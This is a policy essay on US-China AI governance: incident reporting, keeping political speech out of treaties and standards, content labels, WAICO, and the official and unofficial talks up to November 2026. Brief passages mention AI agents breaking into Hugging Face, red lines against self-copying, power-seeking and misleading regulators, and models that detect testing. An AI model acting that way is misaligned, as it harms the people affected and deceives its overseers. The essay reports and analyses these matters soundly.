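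### How a narrow channel could leave speech out

If the channel covers only severe effects across a border, such as a rail shutdown or a poisoning, most disputes about speech should never reach it. An essay that embarrasses the Communist Party or a chatbot's joke about Trump has no such effect. China and the United States already accept a similar rule for nuclear accidents, under a 1986 convention that requires a warning when radioactive material may cross a border and affect another state's safety.

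Limiting reports to each country's own models, as in Bessent's phrase, would help too. Washington would have no reason to tell Beijing that an American chatbot had criticised Xi, and Beijing would have no reason to tell Washington that a Chinese model had written a banned essay. But if either side could also use the line to demand that the other control a model, Beijing could ask Washington to silence an American chatbot in the name of social stability.

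An event should count as an AI incident if it involves physical harm, lost services or unauthorised entry into important systems, not because of how many people saw it or whether it caused unrest. Under the Chinese draft's thresholds, a hacked news site that showed a satirical video of Xi could get the highest grade with a million views, even though the video hurt nobody.

A major deepfake would be a difficult test, because false content can have severe physical and economic effects. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, briefly pushed down American share prices. A more dangerous fake might show a Chinese general announcing that the navy was closing the Taiwan Strait. Ships would turn back, markets would fall, and commanders might put forces on alert before anyone knew where the video came from.

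The channel could help here without having to settle what is true about Taiwan. Chinese officials could report that the general had made no such announcement and that no ships were moving. American officials could check the second claim with satellites. They should not treat the denial as proof, since a government can also call a genuine leaked recording a fake. But both sides would be discussing whether the announcement was forged and whether ships were moving, which is easier to verify than a political argument.

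Countries would find it harder to agree on whether an influence campaign counts as an AI incident. Suppose 50,000 AI-run accounts post about an American election, some spreading lies and others expressing opinions that many real voters hold. If the Chinese government ran the accounts, it would not report itself. If a private group in China ran them, the Chinese government could say the United States was asking it to suppress political speech. China could in turn complain about exiles in the United States who used AI to write thousands of posts against one-party rule.

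The two governments could count forged statements attributed to officials, stolen accounts and tampering with voting systems as incidents, and leave out campaigns that only try to persuade. That would keep most political speech off the line. It would also exclude an influence campaign that changed the result of an election without breaking into anything or impersonating an official. Many Americans would consider such a campaign more serious than a short power cut.

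## Can standards bodies and treaties keep political content out?

Treaties can keep most political content out if negotiators list specific crimes and omit offences against the state. The UN convention on cybercrime does this for the acts its members must punish, but its rules on sharing evidence can still cover political offences. International AI standards avoid the dispute by setting out how companies should manage risks without specifying which risks. This makes the standards easy for countries to share, but leaves each government to decide what counts as a harm.

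### "Information security" or "cybersecurity"?

In 1998, Russia put information technology and international security on the UN's agenda with a resolution. Russia, and later China, wanted rules on "information security", meaning the protection of a country from harmful information as well as from attacks on its computers. The United States and its allies accepted only "cybersecurity", the protection of networks, devices and data. They feared that a treaty on information would let a government treat foreign news or criticism as an attack.

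A regional treaty shows what the wider term can include. China, Russia and four Central Asian states signed the Shanghai Cooperation Organization's *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* in June 2009. It lists six threats. Almost any government would accept the entry on cybercrime, which covers viruses, fraud and child pornography. The fifth threat is information harmful to other states' "socio-political and socio-economic systems, spiritual, moral and cultural environment".

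According to an annex, this includes "distorting the picture of the political and social system" of a state or its foreign and domestic policy. The information does not have to be false or encourage violence, and the annex does not define distortion. A foreign documentary about a protest could therefore count as a security threat even if every fact in it were correct.

The members use the same arrangements for all six threats. Each member names the authorities responsible for the agreement, and these authorities normally consult every six months. The agreement lists cybercrime and terrorism as separate areas of cooperation, but not hostile information. However, the members also agreed to set up joint monitoring of "emerging threats", which the agreement doesn't limit to viruses and fraud.

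Digital Watch's *Shanghai Cooperation Organisation* recounts that four members proposed the idea to the UN in 2011 as a code of conduct. They wanted states to help curb information that undermines other countries' political stability. A revised version in 2015 replaced that phrase with incitement to ethnic, racial or religious hatred, but the UN adopted neither version.

Diplomats made more progress by listing acts that states should avoid. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for state behaviour. These include not damaging another state's critical infrastructure and not attacking the teams that respond to computer emergencies. The experts could agree on these norms without deciding what information is harmful.

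The UN settled on "security of and in the use of" information and communications technologies as the name of the subject. Western officials can read the phrase as cybersecurity, while Russian and Chinese officials can take "use" to include what people publish. The same words appear in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), in a warning that frontier AI could threaten power, finance, telecommunications and transport. The ambiguity has helped the talks continue, but the dispute over content could return whenever someone has to apply the wording.

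### A cybercrime treaty with a short list of crimes

Russia also pressed for a UN treaty on cybercrime, which delegations began negotiating in 2022. They disagreed even about its name. That year's negotiating text has "cybercrime" in square brackets beside "the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes", a phrase that could cover almost any crime committed with a phone.

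Russia's draft would have required every member to punish online calls to overthrow another state's government through subversive or armed activity. It also made spreading extremist material an offence. China proposed punishing false information that could cause serious social disorder. The chair's 2023 draft included none of these proposals. The committee sought consensus but could decide by a two-thirds majority, so a minority could not force the offences through.

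The General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Members must punish 11 kinds of conduct. Most are attacks on computers and data, fraud, forgery or money laundering. Only two are mainly about content: child sexual abuse material, and intimate images shared without the consent of the person shown.

Both of those offences have an identifiable kind of victim, but members can still differ on what they cover. A country may limit the first to material that shows an existing person, which would exclude an AI-generated image of an invented child. The second concerns a recording that was private when it was made, so it may not cover sexual deepfakes at all. The list of offences was short enough for members to agree on, but it leaves out some of the newest harms from AI.

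According to the text on the Cyber Policy Portal, Article 6 bars anyone from interpreting the convention as permitting "suppression of human rights or fundamental freedoms", including the freedoms of expression, opinion and peaceful assembly. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that Iran tried to remove human rights safeguards at the last session and lost every vote. Russia and India were among 23 states that supported deleting the sentence on suppression, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki.

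The sentence's reference to "applicable" human rights law is a weak point. China has never ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, so Chinese officials can argue that the treaty's protection of speech doesn't apply to China.

A state that receives a request for help has stronger protection. It can refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions. It can also refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law, or if helping would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests.

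### How "serious crime" lets politics back in

Critics of the convention worry most about the sharing of electronic evidence, such as emails and account records. Members can ask each other for evidence of the 11 listed offences and of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each country sets its own sentences, so each can decide which of its offences qualify.

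Turkey's maximum sentence for insulting the president is exactly four years, so the offence would qualify. Vietnam's ban on information against the state and Russia's law on "false information" about its army carry much longer sentences and would also qualify. The negotiators refused to make members punish political speech, but a member that already punishes it can ask the others for evidence.

Suppose a Turkish prosecutor wants to identify someone who mocked the president from an anonymous account, and the platform is based in another member state. A British official would probably refuse because Britain has no such offence. But refusal is optional, so a government with a similar law might gladly help, and an overworked official elsewhere might notice only that the offence carries a four-year sentence.

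Walker and Oliveira report that most outside groups feared autocratic governments would use the final text to get data for political repression. Autocracies on good terms with each other can already exchange such data without a treaty, so I expect the added danger mostly in countries between the two camps, where officials may feel that a UN convention obliges them to cooperate.

The EU supports the convention. The case for it in EU Monitor is that it respects EU laws and values and fits with existing treaties, above all the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. The Budapest Convention's evidence rules are broader than the UN convention's because they cover crimes of any severity. But countries outside the Council of Europe need an invitation to join the Budapest Convention, so its members have some control over who can send them requests, while the UN convention is open to every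 state.

The Budapest Convention is also a good model for handling disputed speech. Some European governments wanted to ban racist material online, which the United States could not do under the First Amendment. The drafters put the ban in a separate protocol, and the United States joined the main treaty without joining the protocol.

The same device could bring political content in at the UN. When the General Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention, it asked the negotiators to meet again later to negotiate a protocol on additional crimes. Russia could use those talks to revive the offences it failed to get into the main text. A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, but they could then treat political speech as an internationally recognised cybercrime.

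### INTERPOL's test for mixed cases

INTERPOL passes police requests between 196 countries. Article 3 of its constitution bans any activities of a "political, military, religious or racial character" instead of listing specific crimes. This rules out requests about treason, espionage or criticism of a government. Requests about murder or theft are usually acceptable, but some concern a government's opponents.

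In mixed cases, INTERPOL staff apply a "predominance test" to decide whether the political or the ordinary criminal side is stronger. They look at the alleged acts as well as the name of the charge. They also consider who the suspect is, which country wants them, what other countries have said and the political situation.

If a separatist robs a bank to pay for leaflets, the motive is political, but the robbery hurts people who have nothing to do with the dispute, so the criminal side probably predominates. If the same person is wanted for "supporting terrorism" and the only evidence is the leaflets, the political side predominates. Unlike a list of crimes, the test can give different results for the same charge.

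International bodies have kept political content out in some prominent cases. In 2013 INTERPOL rejected Russia's request for help locating Bill Browder, a financier who campaigned for sanctions on Russian officials. Russia had accused him of financial crimes, but INTERPOL judged the case predominantly political.

In other cases, governments have gotten past the test by describing critics as ordinary criminals. China accused Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, of terrorism, and INTERPOL issued a red notice, a request to find and provisionally arrest him. Police in several countries stopped or detained him before INTERPOL deleted the notice in 2018.

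In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer, on an INTERPOL red notice for vandalising a police station. Australia had already recognised him as a refugee, so under its own policy INTERPOL should not have issued the notice. INTERPOL cancelled it within days, but Thailand held him until February 2019.

INTERPOL has since strengthened its checks before publication, and an independent commission can order it to delete data. These are useful precedents for AI. If one government asked another to suspend a model after an incident, a neutral reviewer could apply a similar test to the request. The reviewer would need the prompts, outputs and logs, because the label "terrorism" proves little in an AI complaint, just as in a red notice. Al-Araibi's detention shows why the review should come before anyone acts on the request.

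### AI standards that leave the harms blank

Most international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. Each country has one member, usually its national standards body. Experts try to reach consensus on a draft, and then the members vote. A draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from members that take part in the committee's work are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. China and the United States both take part, and neither has a veto.

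The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, gives governments more power. Its members can approve a purely technical standard after a four-week comment period if nobody raises a serious objection. When a standard might affect regulation, the ITU consults governments first, and a single government can block approval at the final meeting. A rule restricting or protecting political speech would have little chance under either procedure.

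SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. A company that follows it must decide which of its systems are covered, assess their risks, choose controls, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It must also consider their effects on individuals, groups and societies. An outside auditor can certify that the company meets the standard.

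ISO's drafting rules keep legal requirements out of its standards because laws differ by country, and the same standard has to suit a bank in Brazil and a hospital in Japan. The standard therefore does not specify which answers a chatbot must refuse. The company finds out what its own government requires and adds that to its list of risks.

This is why China could adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a national standard in 2024 while preparing GB/T 45654-2025, which lists political risks. Suppose a Chinese company and an American one both earn ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for their chatbots. The Chinese company lists subversion as a risk, tests for it every month and keeps perfect records. The American company does the same for medical advice. Both certificates are valid, but a foreign buyer can't learn from either one what the chatbot will refuse to discuss.

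Because the standard does not specify any harms, it postpones the dispute more than it settles it. Each company can put both harm prevention and political control into the same risk list, so the standard does not separate the two. It also does not supply a common core of harms, since it omits pathogens and cyberattacks as well as subversion.

The EU has run into this problem without any dispute about censorship. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that international standards on AI risk were a poor fit for the AI Act, because these standards help organisations manage risks to their own objectives, while the Act requires them to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. European standards bodies have therefore had to write their own.

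The postponement is still useful because engineers who share terms, record-keeping and audit methods can compare their work later, even if their governments have not agreed on the harms. A small change would also separate political content control from harm prevention. Certified companies could publish their lists of risks and mark the ones they test only because national law requires it. A foreign buyer could then ignore the entry on subversion and ask for the results on cyberattacks.

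China wants to go further, and the Shanghai conference statement called for countries to recognise each other's AI standards, which would reduce the cost of trade. Recognising an audit method would be fairly safe, but a country that recognised a pass under a Chinese content standard would be accepting a result that depends partly on how the model answered political questions.

CAICT, which runs China's regular safety tests, is also seeking partners. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAICT launched an initiative at the ITU's July 2026 summit to pool evaluation tools and benchmarks worldwide. Other institutes could contribute tests to such a pool without trouble if they could see each test's questions, or at least its subject, and decline tests on "public order and morality".

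### Labels that reveal a fake or trace a speaker

Xiao wants the United States and China to make their systems for labelling and watermarking AI-generated content work together. A joint standard may be harder than it looks, even though nobody has to judge the message, because information that helps a viewer recognise a fake can also help the police find the person who made it.

A visible label is a notice on the screen. A hidden label can be a watermark in the image or sound itself, or metadata, which is information stored in the file. Content Credentials, a system that Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. The signature shows whether anyone has altered the record, but not whether the picture is true. A screenshot usually removes the record, so many developers combine it with a watermark.

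Since September 2025, China has required visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead the public, and metadata in the files. The metadata must show that AI made the content, identify the company that provided the service and include a reference number for the content. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the company must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months.

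The metadata does not have to include the user's name, but the reference number may be enough to identify them, because Chinese law already requires many online services to verify who their users are. An official who finds a satirical video of Xi Jinping could read the number, ask the company which account it belongs to and get a real name. The same steps would identify someone who had cloned a bank manager's voice to steal money.

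California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 also calls for a hidden label with the provider's name, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier. These fields are much like those in the Chinese label, but the Chinese label is more dangerous for a critic because China combines it with identity checks, stored records and laws against political speech.

| Information | How it helps against a fake | How it could harm a speaker |
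|---|---|---|
| "AI made this" | Warns the viewer | Little, though a platform could hide all labelled satire |
| Name of the company or tool | Shows whom to contact about a flaw | Shows officials which company to question |
| Unique number for the file | Links copies of the same fraud | Can lead to the user's account |
| User's identity in company records | Helps police find the fraudster | Helps police find the critic |

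A joint standard could stop after the second row. American and Chinese platforms would recognise each other's labels and show the same warning, while unique numbers stayed in a national module. A platform could remove the number when a file crossed the border, or not display it. Fraud investigations would be somewhat slower, because investigators would have to request the user's identity through legal channels. The government receiving the request could then ask what the alleged crime was and refuse to help if it was political speech, such as a joke about the president.

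The designers of Content Credentials took identity information out of the core technical specification, and a separate group now develops it as an optional addition. A photographer can attach a name to get credit, or leave it out when working under a hostile government.

The EU's approach would also fit. Its AI Act requires machine-readable marks on generated content but does not require the user's identity. Tanner and colleagues note that the Act's transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. An importing country could therefore require the mark and still refuse to pass on anything that identifies the speaker.

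### China's new AI organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body that will promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its headquarters will be in Shanghai.

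More countries soon joined, including Iran and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026. Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that WAICO had 38 founding members, that China was the first to ratify, and that work to set up the organisation was continuing.

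The conference statement lists respect for national sovereignty and "the diversity of civilizations" among WAICO's principles. It also includes a call for countries to respect each other's "social systems". Neither the statement nor the ministry's account of the signing mentions political speech. Xinhua reported that membership would not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others.

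A government that invokes sovereignty may want others to leave its speech rules alone, or it may want them to suppress speech it dislikes. The 2009 Shanghai agreement includes both, since its members promise not to interfere in each other's affairs but also treat hostile information from abroad as a common threat. WAICO's published principles include only non-interference. A democracy might dislike that principle, but it could follow it without censoring anyone.

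Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, expects the World AI Cooperation Organization to do more than its principles suggest. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that training officials, setting technical standards and building networks gradually shape what governments accept as good practice. In the week of the signing, China also submitted a paper promoting "cyber sovereignty" to the UN's permanent forum on information technology security. Caster says that in practice "cyber sovereignty" means deferring to state control of information.

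Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak think tank CEIAS, thinks WAICO so far looks more like a way to group projects that China already runs with developing countries than a body for writing norms. She expects China's standards to spread more through its models and infrastructure than through documents. Xinhua's list of the organisation's priorities supports her view, since training, technology sharing and industrial cooperation come first.

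Their views are compatible. A ministry in another country can adopt a Chinese model, including its political answers, without any treaty, and a training course can teach officials to treat those answers as safe. But Blablová points out that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, so WAICO could do good by encouraging stricter tests. Its effect will depend largely on whether its courses teach harm prevention and content control as one subject.

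### The UN dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance includes the countries that stayed out of WAICO. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Safe AI and human rights were two of the session's four themes, so governments could discuss harm and speech at the same meeting under separate headings.

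The session produced a summary by its two chairs but no binding rules. The first two areas of "emerging convergence" in the summary were AI's promise for development and the gaps in computing power, data and skills, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues report that in written submissions before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption, growth and liberty.

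Many developing countries have their own reasons to defend sovereignty. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, argued that regulation should aim for "interoperability, not uniformity" and leave room for local conditions. It also called for finance, technology transfer and open-source AI. A government may want the freedom to set its own rules so that it can build a local industry, protect a minority language or censor its opponents. Negotiators should not assume that the motive is censorship, but a general clause on "policy space" would protect all three uses.

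The dialogue's scientific panel has been more careful to stay out of politics. Its 40 members reviewed the evidence on AI but made no policy recommendations, because the panel's chairs thought recommendations would politicise its work. That makes its findings easier for rival governments to use, but leaves those governments to decide what to do.

At the UN dialogue in Geneva, Secretary-General António Guterres stressed the need for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify them, as a session chair recalled in a UN transcript. This is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves the harms unspecified, because a baseline must tell testers which harms to look for. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues saw international reports converging on subjects including cyberattacks and biological risks. The dialogue has a mandate for only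 one more session, in New York in May 2027.

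## What have unofficial and official talks achieved?

Hardly any results of the unofficial or official talks concern speech. The unofficial talks have produced lists of severe AI dangers that Chinese and Western experts both want to prevent, and a glossary that helps the two sides understand each other's terms. Official talks have moved more slowly. The American and Chinese governments have both published a commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and have agreed to warn each other of AI incidents. The only source for the newest result, an agreement to involve humans in major military action, is an American official.

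### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The oldest series of talks, on AI in national security, began in October 2019. Brookings holds it with the Tsinghua security centre that ran the February 2026 talks in Munich. It has gone through twelve rounds, with delegations of nearly 40 experts, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, pay for the meetings. Independence from government money helped the series survive a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of president in Washington.

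Its main product is a glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024, with a new version in January 2026. The glossary gives American and Chinese definitions side by side. That layout would suit a word like *anquan*, because Washington would resist a single definition that included political security and Beijing would resist one that left it out. With two definitions, readers can see how the meanings differ, and neither government has to concede.

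The glossary also settles nothing, and it doesn't seem to have spread widely. China Focus calls the glossary's definitions of "frontier model" and "autonomous capability" more precise than either government's, but finds no mechanism for getting them to NIST.

R. David Edelman, who had taken part in the dialogue for seven years, discussed it in a 2026 interview with Ryan Hass of Brookings. The summary of Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) mentions shared concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks, and the prospects for new talks between the governments. The cyber and biological risks are both easy to describe without taking a political view.

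Most of what outsiders know about the series comes from people with a stake in it. The China Focus piece, a runner-up in an annual essay contest, argues for more exchanges of this kind. Yaqi Li, who wrote it, is a recent graduate who has held research posts at two Fudan University centres that work on AI governance or relations with the United States. The essay's facts about dates and funders are probably right, but its praise for the dialogue deserves more caution.

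### Five red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety involve more scientists than security specialists. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, has convened five sessions since October 2023, first at Ditchley Park in England and then in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

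The Beijing session, in March 2024, produced the best-known text. Its signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
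- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines

None of the five red lines protects a government from criticism. The one on deception could easily have restricted speech, because China's AI regulator is also its internet censor, but it covers only deception about the other four dangers. A chatbot that behaved well in official tests and then wrote banned essays for its users would have misled a regulator without crossing that line.

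Some of the list's terms are open to dispute. "Unduly" doesn't specify how much power is too much, and "human approval" raises the same problem as "controllable", since a state may insist that the human be one of its own officials. The lines on weapons and cyberattacks are clearer because they refer to existing treaties and to damage that can be estimated in money.

Later sessions shifted their focus from what to forbid to ways of enforcing it. In Venice in September 2024, participants called AI safety a global public good and proposed emergency preparedness agreements, a framework in which developers show that their models are safe, and independent research on ways to verify such claims. The Shanghai session in July 2025 dealt with AI deception, and participants issued a statement calling for red lines that governments could verify. The related Singapore Consensus of 2025 set out research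 priorities and had 88 signatories from 11 countries.

None of these texts is binding. In July 2026, 28 months after scientists drew the Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face and did something very close to what it forbids. Whether they crossed the line depends on how serious the losses were. The statement did not create a body that could decide this, and no company had promised to stop if the line was crossed.

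The organisers also chose people who were likely to agree. Scientists who think catastrophic risk is a distraction have little reason to travel to Venice to sign a statement about it, and the same is probably true of Chinese officials whose job is to police speech. The statements show that some prominent researchers in both countries agree on a list of dangers. They are much weaker evidence of what researchers in either country think in general, and even weaker evidence of what officials think.

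### Private meetings with AI companies

In January 2024 the Financial Times reported on two confidential meetings held in Geneva in July and October 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere took part, along with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the meetings, and American, British and Chinese officials knew about them. Subjects included the risks of AI and investment in safety research.

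One advantage of these meetings over the scientists' dialogues was that companies can change their models without waiting for a treaty. But the participants published no joint text, so outsiders can't check what they agreed, whether any company acted on it, or whether censorship came up.

### Did anyone rule censorship out?

China Focus describes no session on censorship in the Brookings-Tsinghua or scientists' series, and no rule against raising it. Participants seem, understandably, to have passed over the subject. A Western scientist could not expect to change China's speech laws at a meeting about pathogens, and a Chinese colleague who criticised those laws in front of foreigners would take a risk and gain nothing.

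Chinese experts also leave political content out of their own lists of subjects for cooperation. AI Safety in China summarised several such lists from the week of the Beijing summit in May 2026. Xiao Qian, of the Tsinghua centre, named cyber and biological threats. Her colleague Sun Chenghao listed loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University added fraud and attacks on critical infrastructure. None of these summaries includes "ideological security", which is in TC260's 2024 framework.

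Cai came closest to proposing a formal limit. She wanted cooperation to have a "bounded scope", and warned that "AI security should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open models or scientific exchange as security threats. She was presumably thinking of American export controls, but her warning would apply equally to a Chinese regulator who treats a banned essay as a safety failure.

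Leaving censorship unmentioned is a fragile way to exclude it, because if either side raises it or asks for help with it, the other cannot point to an agreed limit. Britain set a firmer boundary by stating publicly that its AI institute would not work on freedom of speech. A similar sentence would be harder to write in a US-China text because both governments would first have to name what they were excluding.

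Official accounts already describe AI misuse too vaguely to separate political content control from harm prevention. After the Geneva talks of May 2024, the White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by" China, which could mean cyberattacks, or surveillance and censorship. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Xi, in Washington in September 2026, called for joint efforts to prevent "misuse and abuse" of AI. A Chinese official could apply that phrase to a dissident's use of a chatbot as well as a terrorist's.

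### From Geneva to a nuclear commitment

Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The only session under Biden took place in Geneva six months later and drifted into politics and trade. The two governments issued separate accounts, and in its account China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry.

At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this statement in their published accounts, which makes it the best-documented result of official US-China talks on AI. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva session for the statement. That is possible, since the session took place six months earlier, but many other things could have led to the statement in that time, including the presidents' wish for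 a final achievement.

The commitment required little of Washington, because the United States, Britain and France had already stated in 2022 that humans would stay in control of their nuclear decisions. China's agreement was new. The commitment doesn't restrict AI elsewhere in a nuclear force, for example in software that analyses radar data to warn a president of incoming missiles. Sun proposes extending it to Russia and other nuclear powers and working out more detailed red lines, because he considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

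Official talks then stopped for about two years. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for them to resume. In February, at the Munich Security Conference, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers Boeing aircraft, soybeans, beef and poultry but does not mention AI, although Bessent had called the coming AI talks one of the visit's three most important achievements. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a similar mismatch in the two governments' overall accounts, with Washington "advertising deals" and Beijing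 "advertising a doctrine".

Bessent thought the talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, during the eighth round of US-China trade consultations. Officials who were also negotiating tariffs therefore oversaw it, at least on the Chinese side, where the Commerce Ministry made the announcement. This arrangement gave AI a regular place in meetings that both leaders cared about, but it also created a risk that one side would withhold safety information to win a trade concession.

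At the Washington summit that followed, the two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel in nearly the same words, but they used different names for the technology. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used "AI" throughout, so the agreement about the name appears only in the American account.

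The summit brought no major breakthrough, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, although analysts valued the new working groups. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

American specialists proposed modest goals for the next round of talks. At a Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan suggested that the two sides start with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, including cases that were already public. Matt Sheehan wanted technical exchanges on how to evaluate loss of control and test models that notice they are being tested. James Lewis, who has negotiated with Chinese officials, preferred standards and guidelines. He thought arms control was an unsuitable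 model, partly because negotiators lack the necessary data. China Daily's report of the event ends with the hope that the November talks would become a structured, continuing dialogue and that the two sides would gain a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, even though the US Commerce Department had moved three days earlier to further restrict China's access to advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the major remaining disputes. The meeting was some progress compared with Geneva in 2024, because a quarrel over technology no longer crowded out discussion of AI risk altogether.

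The next day, Bessent announced the most ambitious result so far, saying on television that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he also spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, but insisted that competition would not affect the agreement.

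His wording leaves much undefined. "Any military decisions" would cover a drone that picks a target during a battle, while "major military actions" probably would not. Being "involved" is also weaker than being in control, since an officer who approves an AI's attack plan in ten seconds without reading it is still involved. The nuclear commitment is tighter because it specifies a single decision and puts it under human control.

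China's published account does not confirm the agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's proposal and does not mention military AI. It says the two sides "agreed" only to map out an action plan for the relationship. The account appeared before Bessent spoke, so it is not a denial of what he said. The leaders may have agreed in conversation on something Chinese officials did not want to put in writing.

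| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Concern about misuse of AI, including by China | Complaint about American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | AI absent from the fact sheet; Bessent announces talks | Agreement to set up an AI dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | "AI" dialogue and incident channel |
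| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent reports agreement on major military action | Xi calls for human control; no mention of military AI |

Only the Lima and Washington results appear in both governments' accounts. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions the AI dialogue session that both governments had promised for November. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If China's account of that meeting repeated the military agreement, that agreement would appear in both governments' accounts, as the nuclear one does.

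According to the Shenzhen account, Xi said that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had produced good results and could go deeper. This is encouraging, though it has little to do with frontier risks. It suggests that police in the two countries can work together on a crime with identifiable victims even though their governments disagree widely about what people may say online.

### Experts, incidents or leaders?

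Supporters of unofficial talks can point out that two of Xiao's four proposals entered the official agenda within six months. Xiao, deputy director of the centre that runs the Tsinghua side of the Brookings dialogue, made the proposals on 12 May, the day before Trump's visit began. She suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation, exercises based on AI scenarios, a dialogue on terms and risk frameworks, and ways to communicate about AI incidents. The governments agreed on an incident channel in September, and in November Bessent said he expected to exchange methods for evaluating and testing models.

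People can carry ideas into government too. A month before the Geneva meeting, Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official until 2023, wrote with Hass about preparing for US-China talks on AI. China Focus gives the example of Jade Leung, who went from an Oxford research centre with many contacts in this field to a senior post at the British AI institute. Her move is a clear case of an expert entering government, but Britain does not take part in the US-China talks.

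Similar ideas do not prove influence. TC260's February 2024 safety document includes a sentence about AI that deceives people or copies itself. It came out shortly before the scientists meeting in Beijing drew red lines about the same things, so the Beijing statement can't have inspired it. Both may have drawn on the first session at Ditchley Park, or on research that anyone could read. An emergency line between rivals is an even more familiar idea, as Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963.

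The timing also suggests that meetings between experts were not enough to bring governments together. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years when the Geneva talks went badly, and it continued through the two years in which officials did not talk about AI at all.

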